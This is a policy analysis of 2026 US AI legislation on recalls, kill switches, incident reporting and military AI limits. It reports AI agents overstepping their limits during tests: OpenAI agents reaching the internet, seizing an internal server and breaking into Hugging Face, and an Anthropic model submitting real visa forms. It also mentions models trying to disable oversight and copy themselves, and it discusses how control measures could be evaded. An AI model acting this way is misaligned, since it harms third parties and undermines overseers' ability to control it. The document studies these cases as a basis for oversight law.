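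The developer could encrypt the weights so that only the official program could read them. But that program would have to decrypt them on the user's computer, where a skilled user could make an unprotected copy. The developer could instead train the model to work only when it receives a current permit from the regulator. Further training might remove this dependence, as it can remove a model's safety training.

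A copy on a computer with no internet connection would not receive the termination signal either. The official program could be designed to stop running unless it received a new permit every week, but then a technical fault at the regulator could shut down every compliant copy at once. A criminal or a foreign government that stole the regulator's codes could do the same on purpose.

Russell's scheme would mostly work on people who were willing to comply, and its value would depend on the defect. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it or let the regulator switch it off. If the model gives bad medical advice, the recall has removed most of the danger. If it is exceptionally good at breaking into computers, the 1,000 people who still have it may include the criminals who most want to use it.

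Russell's long-term answer was hardware that would not run unsafe programs. In a simple version, a chip would check every program for a digital signature from an approved authority and run only those that had one. Game consoles already do roughly this to block unauthorized games. To recall a model, the authority would cancel its signature and send the change to every chip. This would be harder to defeat than termination code, because the user could not just choose another program.

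The chip would have to check the model's weights as well as the program that runs them, since an approved program could otherwise load a recalled model. Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so a student who adapted a model on a laptop would need a new signature. Russell's own version would be stricter, since it would require a proof of safety instead of a signature.

Existing computers would also remain in use for years. Controlling only the chips in data centers would be quicker, but the Fudan researchers' experiments included a self-copying model small enough to run on a personal computer. The authority would also gain enormous power over what people could do with their own computers. For the foreseeable future, a regulator worried about an open-weight model would have to block its release while the developer still controlled the only copies.

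### Recall clauses in AI bills

A limited search found no AI bill in the current Congress that would require a company to recall a model. The best evidence is Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm updated on August 3. Its summaries of bills that restrict AI developers and deployers don't mention recalling a model or withdrawing it from the market. But the tracker covers only selected bills, and a short summary could leave out a minor clause.

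The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow emergency orders to suspend or shut down a model. Two other bills would leave withdrawal to the company. The first, the AI LEAD Act from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make developers liable for harm caused by their systems, which might persuade a company to withdraw a dangerous product before more people sued. The second would protect companies from antitrust law if they agreed with each other to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model.

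The AI Children's Toy Safety Act (H.R. 8382), introduced by Rep. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, comes closest to including a stop-sale clause. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would forbid anyone to make, import, sell or distribute a children's toy that contains an AI chatbot. It would treat a violation as a breach of the Consumer Product Safety Act. A company would have to stop selling such a toy even if the chatbot had never said anything harmful. The developer could still offer the same chatbot on a website.

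Mondaq describes a bill in Congress that would have made it easier for the Consumer Product Safety Commission to recall certain goods sold directly to Americans from China. The bill would have created a presumption in the Commission's favor, which a company could still have tried to rebut. An AI bill could similarly presume that a model is unsafe once the regulator has shown that the model copied itself without authorization, unless the developer proves otherwise.

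Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, proposed more cautious substitute text for the *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026*. It would require a study and a joint action plan on how companies market and sell AI toys.

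## Emergency shutdown bills

A shutdown order stops or limits a running AI system, perhaps for only a few hours, whereas a recall ends the sale of a product. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issue shutdown orders and would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch. Reps. Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced it on July 23, 2026.

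OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, but the sponsors had probably settled most of the bill's wording before they knew about it, which may be why the bill fits the break-in so badly. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days before the disclosure. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* nonetheless presented the bill as Congress's response.

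### Which companies the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product built on one, and offer the technology to others through a hosted service or a similar channel. A company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

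A price threshold is less stable than one based on the number of operations. If cloud prices fell by a quarter, a training run that cost $120 million would cost $90 million, and the bill might no longer cover the same model. The bill leaves DHS to determine the market price but does not specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current one.

Under the revenue condition, a new model might not count until the year after its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a particular model, Fable 5 would not have brought Anthropic under the bill until 2027, after the company had released a successor. A court might avoid this result by treating all Claude models, or all GPT models, as one technology.

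DHS could fix both problems itself, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities and how companies release model weights. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. At a conference on December 1, Lieu argued that Congress should set broad standards and let agencies carry them out, because detailed requirements in a statute could need revisiting as the technology changes, according to Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*.

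A developer that only publishes a model's weights for download would probably not be covered, since it does not offer the model through a hosted service. A cloud company that ran the same model for paying customers could be covered if it earned enough from that service. The company could switch off its own service, but not the copies on other people's computers.

### What the off switch must do

A covered company would have to be able to stop an AI system from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend particular users and shut the system down completely. DHS would write the rules within 90 days of enactment. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving an operation that depends on it to an older version. If a power company used an AI system to balance its grid, for example, switching to the previous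 version might be much safer than stopping the system.

The bill gives the department 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system. Companies might therefore have to comply with the binding rules three months before the department publishes those standards.

The bill also makes a generous exception for failures caused by a technical defect, which don't count as violations if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a mistake that a company finds in a drill, but the exception could also cover an off switch that failed in an emergency. OpenAI took nine days to find and stop every version of its research model in July, and under this clause it could have argued that the delay was not a violation.

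### Incidents that would allow an order

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
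- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario occurs.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to the system's own weights.

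Only one of the four incidents requires harm. A model that hid a single trivial action from its monitor would meet the definition. This bill's definition of losing control is narrower than the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill because disobedience has to serve an unintended goal. Under the testing bill, a chatbot that wrote more words than instructed could qualify.

The clause about weights is the closest the bill comes to Russell's ban on self-replication. It is stricter in one way, because DHS could act as soon as an agent gained unauthorized access to its weights, before any copy was running. But if a company let an agent manage the servers that store the agent's own weights, the agent could send them to an outside computer without gaining unauthorized access. DHS would then have to show that the agent was pursuing an unintended goal, and the company might reply that the agent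 was only using a bad method to finish its assigned task.

No clause specifically covers break-ins. An AI agent that entered a hospital's network and looked around would cause far less than $100 million in damage. DHS could still classify the intrusion as a loss of control, but that would raise the same argument about goals and methods. Under the two-permission draft for copying and the similar draft for break-ins, a regulator would only need to check whether the right people had given permission.

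Russell also wanted a company to use its kill switch whenever its system copied itself or broke into another computer. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company that discovered such a copy might have to report it but could keep the system running until DHS ordered otherwise. The bill would not require DHS to issue an order, and any order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. For a copy that did no damage, DHS might only require the company to slow the system down or suspend one account.

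### From the report to the appeal

The company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that defends against hacking. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

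A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, notify users where it could, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators find out what went wrong. DHS would check compliance through audits, inspections or forensic work, and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

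The company would have 48 hours to petition DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would then have five days to answer, and the petition would count as denied if it did not. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week after the shutdown for an answer. The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

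The Kill Switch Act's procedure is clearer than the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June, when it named no standard and held no hearing. But the act sets no time limit on an order and does not say what a company must do to have it lifted. A company that repaired its model in the third month of an order would have missed both deadlines for challenging it and would depend on DHS to withdraw it. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would expire after 45 days, and its final orders after 90 unless the government made new findings.

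A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but DHS would first have to give it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The larger penalty would be ruinous for a company that barely met the revenue condition, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would lose more than $20 million in revenue each day the system was offline, so paying the penalty could be cheaper than obeying. DHS could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that defied a judge's order would risk contempt of court.

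### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face break-in

The sponsors said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that the bill addressed the problems raised by the Hugging Face break-in and by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. DHS probably could not have issued an order in either case.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two obstacles to applying the bill to the Hugging Face break-in. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. Most of the activity in the break-in came from a research model that OpenAI had never released.

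The third-party condition is probably the smaller obstacle, because the bill applies it to companies. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it could meet the condition. The definition of a covered system contains only the $100 million cost test, which an unreleased model can also meet. Under this reading, DHS could have ordered OpenAI to stop both the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model on sale that was also involved. OpenAI could have argued that the bill covers a company only for the systems it sells.

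The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the definition of losing control repeats this condition. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power.

DHS's best reply would have been that the agents' activity outside the test environment was not part of the test. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have answered that its agents were still taking the test because they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. OpenAI probably had the better argument, so while the agents were still inside Hugging Face's servers, DHS would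 have had to decide whether to risk losing in court.

The exclusion might not have covered an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during training runs, because training is not normally a form of testing. If this counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by about June 10, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. DHS could then have ordered OpenAI to stop the runs.

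Anthropic's and Meta's models also entered other companies' systems during tests, so the exclusion would probably apply to those incidents too. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, which came to light in October. During a test, Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August, none of which the department processed.

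Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC on August 6 that Congress needed to pass his bill in 2026 because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorized hacks of other companies (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). A week later, he opened an op-ed, *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), with the Hugging Face break-in. These incidents are good evidence that companies need a way to stop their models quickly, but weaker evidence for the bill's specific text, because the hacks that companies had disclosed by then all happened during tests.

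Excluding some tests is reasonable because red teams try to make models misbehave, and a company that had to report every success to the government might test less thoroughly. But the drafters could have excluded only behavior that stays inside the test environment. That narrower exclusion would exempt a model that tried to disable a simulated off switch but still cover one that reached a real company's servers.

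The Fable case falls outside the bill for a different reason. The model found software vulnerabilities because Amazon's researchers asked it to. It had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or pursued a goal of its own. The bill's four incidents concern systems that disobey their developers or cause great damage, and a model can help the wrong person without doing either. The Commerce Department could keep using export controls in such cases, because the Kill Switch Act would not limit that power.

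### Objections to a government switch

The Next Web objected that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Lieu answered in the July announcement that the federal government should have "the clear authority and process" to stop rogue models. The June dispute partly supports him, because the administration had already taken two models offline without such a law. Under the Kill Switch Act, it would at least have to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend its order in court.

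But the list of incidents might not stop an official from using a shutdown to punish a company. Any large developer's model may sooner or later hide something it did from a monitor, and the bill allows a shutdown for that even if it causes no harm. The company could argue in court that a full shutdown was disproportionate, but its model could stay offline until the court ruled. Abuse would be harder if the bill required a risk of serious harm for every shutdown, or if orders expired after a few days unless a judge extended them.

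The bill also raises a civil liberties problem for account holders. After a covered incident, DHS could order a company to suspend an account that the department had identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill gives only the company a right to petition or seek review. A journalist or political campaigner who lost access would have to rely on the company to object, or find another legal basis for a lawsuit.

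Supporters worry more about the danger of having no switch. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in the sponsors' announcement that no law guarantees that the leading companies can stop their systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, pointed to controlled tests in which models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. On the cost to industry, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expected companies that could stop their agents to release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, many companies should want to build an off switch even without a law, although a company might still neglect it to save time.

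The sponsors also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. As they describe it, the question was about companies' ability to stop a system, so the poll is weaker evidence of support for letting DHS decide when to stop one.

### Kennedy's bill and Paul's objection

On September 16, 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. He said it would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The developer, not the federal government, would be responsible for deciding when to use the switch. Kennedy worried that a model might repeatedly improve itself until people could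 no longer control it.

His approach prevents an administration from using the switch against a company it dislikes, but it relies on companies to stop their own products in time. OpenAI could have ended the misbehaving test run on June 27, but its on-call team saw no need to. A legal duty to have an off switch would not have changed that, but Russell's duty to use it after specified behavior might have.

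Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which was enough to block the request. He argued that the requirement was open-ended and could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could cause more delay.

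The next day, Paul told reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate "an entire industry" in a single day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry and debate the regulations first. This is a reasonable objection to passing a broad technology law without a recorded vote, but it is less persuasive against kill switch laws in general, since Congress had been holding hearings and forums on AI for more than three years.

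Paul's example also applies less well to the House bill. A medical practice that used prescription software would not have to build a switch, because it would not earn $500 million from the technology. The software could still stop working if DHS shut down the model it was built on, so doctors would need a backup. To prepare for this, the bill lets DHS require companies to be able to move users to another system or an older version.

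One senator's objection is weak evidence of how a majority would have voted. But Kennedy was pessimistic, telling Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act. Everett and Gold (2026) had reported that morning in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. Democrats generally favored heavier regulation, but Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that both parties were divided internally.

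### Finding and reporting rogue agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act would seek national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous AI agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (September 21, 2026). The bill comes from Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

This approach could help when an agent is running somewhere that the developer's shutdown switch cannot stop it. If an agent copied itself to a university's server, the developer might not know that the copy existed, and the university would be in the best position to find it. Hugging Face detected and stopped OpenAI's agents without knowing who had built them. Smaller organizations are less likely to do the same. The two companies that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed that Claude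 had broken into their systems. A standard could list what organizations should look for, though an agent that behaves like an ordinary employee or program would still be hard to find.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous activity to the government. A House member introduced it on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The sponsor appears to have been Moran, who joined Lieu on the Kill Switch Act a month later.

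Developers would have seven days after discovering an incident to report it to the Commerce Department and could be fined up to $2 million for violations, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). If the incident posed a high risk of serious harm, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours of receiving the report. Reportable events would include a model trying to bypass its controls, gain unauthorized access or resist shutdown. Developers might also have to report dangerous capabilities involving hacking or critical infrastructure, even if the model had not used them.

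Unauthorized access is close to Russell's second red line, and the bill appears to cover attempts as well as successful break-ins. The consequence is much milder than he wanted, because a company that filed its report on time could keep selling the model.

The deadline's length could matter a great deal in a fast-moving case. The table below applies three bills' deadlines to events at OpenAI, assuming that its agents' behavior met each bill's definition of an incident. OpenAI staff had noticed forbidden internet access by May 26, and on July 4 they found that agents had taken control of an internal server.

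| Bill | Time allowed | Report due if the clock started on May 26 | Report due if it started on July 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | May 29 | July 7 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | June 2 | July 11 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | June 10 | July 19 |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's servers from July 11 to July 13. If the reporting period had started in July, only the 72-hour deadline would have required a report before the break-in began. If it had started in May, even the bill with the longest deadline would have given the government a month's warning. The definition of a reportable incident may therefore matter more than the length of the deadline.

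The White House has since asked for faster reports without waiting for a statute. In October, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. The task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies, including CISA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Companies have strong reasons to cooperate with the White House, but the announcement does not create fines or a right to court review, as a statute could.

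### OpenAI's own halt system

Companies can build shutdown systems without a legal requirement. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers.

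OpenAI can apparently stop a system's output, the first capability on the House bill's list, in less than a minute. This weakens the argument that a kill switch would be too difficult or expensive for the companies the bill covers.

However, the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. In July, OpenAI did not trace the break-in to its own models until 12 days after its agents got back on the internet. The nine-day delay after that came from an overlooked version of the model. A fast switch helps only if the company knows which jobs to stop. It also would not stop a copy running on someone else's computer, which Russell's termination obligation was meant to cover.

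OpenAI also decides when to use its system and could change or abandon it. The Kill Switch Act would make the ability to stop a model a legal requirement and let DHS check that an ordered shutdown had happened. But the bill does not require regular drills. DHS might be able to add them in its rules, and a drill would be a good way to find an overlooked copy of a model.

### Prospects after the 2026 elections

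None of these four bills had become law by early December 2026. Eleven other AI bills got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported.

Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. He called it "a common sense idea" that Congress could handle in that time. On November 18, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, which makes him the fourth-ranking House Democrat from January. His party will control the House then, and he expects more hearings and votes on AI.

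At the December 1 conference, Lieu said he would release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. The bill would set minimum federal standards that states could strengthen. He told the industry and the administration that avoiding regulation was no longer an option.

If Congress does not pass the Kill Switch Act before January 3, 2027, Lieu and Moran will have to introduce it again. They could then narrow the exclusion for testing, now that they know how the Hugging Face break-in happened.

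## Narrow bans that Congress did write

Members of Congress have been more willing to write outright bans on a single use of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons. In April 2023, three months before Russell suggested a similar ban in a footnote, Ted Lieu introduced a House bill on nuclear launches with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the Senate version, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (S. 1394). The House bill had 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics.

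### The nuclear launch bill

The bill would have barred the government from spending money to use an autonomous weapons system that was not under "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. It used the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, which is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. It defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets, and over the time, location and manner of use.

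An ordinary nuclear missile would have remained legal because, although it steers itself after launch, officers choose the target and when to fire. A computer that picked targets and fired by itself would clearly have broken the rule.

It is harder to tell whether the bill covered a machine that fired at preset targets whenever it lost contact with commanders. No person would control the timing of the launch, but the Pentagon could argue that the machine was not an autonomous weapons system, because people had selected the targets in advance. The bill also restricted only spending "to use" such a system, so the Pentagon might have been free to build and test one.

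The ban also would not have covered an AI system that wrongly told the president that enemy missiles were on the way, since the president would still have decided whether to launch. The bill did state that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but only in a nonbinding sense of Congress.

This ban applied to the government's use of AI, so a company whose model could plan a nuclear strike would not have violated it or had to change the model. But an official who spent money on a forbidden system would probably have broken the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending that Congress has not authorized and carries criminal penalties for willful violations.

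The Pentagon already had a policy that was stricter in one respect. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to cover the false warning that the bill left out. But a new administration can replace such a policy without asking Congress. The bill's sponsors said in a press release, republished by Framingham Source, that they wanted to guard against "any future change in policy".

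ProPublica (2023) lists only one step for the Senate version of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* after its introduction on May 1, a referral to the Committee on Armed Services. Neither chamber passed the bill, and it expired in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, marks it as defunct.

### What became law in December 2024

Congress put a much weaker provision into the defense policy bill for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2024. According to AGORA's copy, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the provision makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three things to protect: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions".

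Section 1638 states a policy but does not cut off funding, and the section itself sets no penalty for an official who ignores it. It also omits the 2023 bill's definition of human control and its rule on targets. If a computer chose the targets and timing of a strike, the president approved, and an officer turned a key, the officer's act might count as a positive human action, even though people would not have had the control over targets and timing that the 2023 bill required.

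The law is broader than the bill in one way. Its clause on messages would cover an AI system that mistook a forged launch order for a real one, even if no autonomous weapon was involved. But the section encourages some uses of AI related to nuclear weapons. In a nonbinding passage, Congress said that the considered use of AI, with particular care to avoid compromising the country's most critical strategic assets, could strengthen early warning networks.

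The advocacy group Encode, which worked with both Armed Services Committees on the wording, called the measure the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. It may have been the first statute on the subject, but the 2022 review had already set a policy. Encode also wrote that the measure "ensures" human control, which is too strong because the section only states what should happen. The section is still useful in practice because an administration that wanted to automate a launch would have to contradict an act of Congress.

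On November 16, 2024, five weeks before the law took effect, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected this position with section 1638. The leaders addressed the decision to use the weapons, while section 1638 covers carrying it out. The Lima statement was not a treaty, and it gave neither country a way to inspect the other's systems. Still, it showed that the ban would put the United States at little disadvantage in its competition with China, at least if China kept its word.

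### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The next group of bills grew out of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for all lawful purposes. In early 2026 it cut ties with the company and designated it a supply chain risk, and President Trump told civilian agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported.

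A statute could settle much of this dispute without giving a company a veto over military operations. If Congress banned a use of AI, a contract for "all lawful purposes" would no longer permit it. The ban would also apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching from Anthropic to a more accommodating company.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) on March 17. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon also could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or solely because of constitutionally protected activity. Autonomous weapons could not use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

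The Secretary of Defense could waive the rule on lethal force, but not the rules on nuclear weapons and surveillance. A waiver would last up to a year and could be renewed for up to another year. The Secretary would have to certify that extraordinary national security circumstances required the waiver, and that the weapon was no more likely than trained human operators under equivalent conditions to produce a result its commander did not intend.

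This second condition resembles the maximum failure rate in Russell's nuclear power example, except that human performance sets the limit. It would be hard to show honestly that a weapon met it. If human operators made one serious error in every 1,000 engagements, the Pentagon would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that the weapon did no worse. It would also need good records of human errors in the same conditions, and an enemy could change those conditions by inventing a new decoy. Even a weapon that met the standard might cause more mistakes in total if it let commanders attack many more targets.

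### Gillibrand's stricter version

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which she introduced on June 2. Its nuclear clause covers selecting targets as well as launching weapons. The clause would apply even if people checked the computer's choices, whereas the 2023 bill allowed autonomous targeting under meaningful human control. Gillibrand's bill would probably outlaw a program that proposed a list of nuclear targets for officers to approve.

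Slotkin would allow autonomous weapons with enough human judgment, but Gillibrand would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy or use them, with exceptions mainly for defense. A ship's automatic gun could shoot down a swarm of incoming drones to protect the crew if an operator supervised it. The Pentagon could not build a drone that searched for and attacked enemy soldiers by itself, because the exception for local defense covers only military objects, not people.

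The Pentagon could ask Congress to approve a particular forbidden weapon system for a stated mission. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, and the approval would expire after three years. This would be easier than passing an ordinary law because the bill limits Senate debate to ten hours, so a minority could not block a vote by prolonging debate.

Her surveillance clause is more detailed than Slotkin's. It lists forbidden purposes, such as matching a person's identity across datasets, mapping their contacts, assigning them a threat score or putting them on a watchlist. But it protects only "United States persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents, so it would not cover a foreign student on a visa. Slotkin's bill would, because it protects individuals and groups in the United States regardless of immigration status.

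Gillibrand's bill also has a reporting rule that comes closer to Russell's concerns than any of its weapons clauses. Companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon would have to report within 72 hours if a model autonomously tried to exfiltrate its weights or gain unauthorized access to the systems that held them. They would have seven days to report other "materially concerning" behavior, including deception and unauthorized autonomous action.

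If OpenAI held a covered contract, the seven-day rule might have applied when the company found that its agents had taken control of an internal server. But the bill would not require a company to stop the model, and it would not cover a developer that sold nothing to the Pentagon.

### The Senate committee's ban

Six days after Gillibrand introduced her bill, Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, both senior Democrats on defense, introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. According to a memo that Axios saw, the bill would require human oversight and a manual override until AI systems reached "a reliability threshold". The oversight requirement could therefore loosen as the systems improved, but the nuclear ban has no such condition in the memo.

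On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense policy bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the AI sections largely follow the Coons-Reed bill and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets.

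If enacted, this clause would add the prohibition that section 1638 left out. But it might create uncertainty about whether AI may advise the president. If a program compared the president's options and recommended a strike, a court or a Pentagon lawyer could say either that the program had only informed the decision or that the president had used AI "for" the decision, which the clause forbids. Congress could avoid this problem by stating whether AI may recommend a launch.

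For other weapons, the draft keeps the Pentagon's existing phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. It adds some detail by requiring systems to let operators supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control. Systems would also have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check whether the weapons worked against enemies who adapted to them, which may be difficult because the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

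Several senators contributed to the defense bill's AI provisions. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added language to ensure that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Slotkin presented the AI limits as her own bill in her *Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), although she voted against the defense bill as a whole.

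Before the committee met, Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that she expected the committee's starting draft to include her text. She took this as a sign of bipartisan agreement, since a controversial provision would have been left out. This is good evidence of support in the committee, but it does not show what the full Senate or the House would accept.

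The limits on surveillance are less certain. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association found the ban's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. A vague rule would matter most in the kind of case that worried Anthropic, where an agency buys commercial data in bulk and uses AI to combine it into profiles. Gillibrand's bill specifically forbids using purchased data mainly to get around legal protections.

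None of these bills would keep AI out of the armed forces. Slotkin's begins by stating that the United States must "aggressively adopt" it, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its draft also calls for a system to deploy AI agents across the Pentagon "at scale and speed". One critic, González, called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI, according to *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. That criticism is fair for autonomous weapons, most of which the committee's text would allow with enough human judgment, but less fair for the nuclear clause, which is a real but narrow prohibition.

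### Where the nuclear and military bans stand

The House took a softer approach to AI in targeting than a ban. In its markup, it asked the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI systems that support, recommend or materially influence decisions on using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover even a program that only gave advice.

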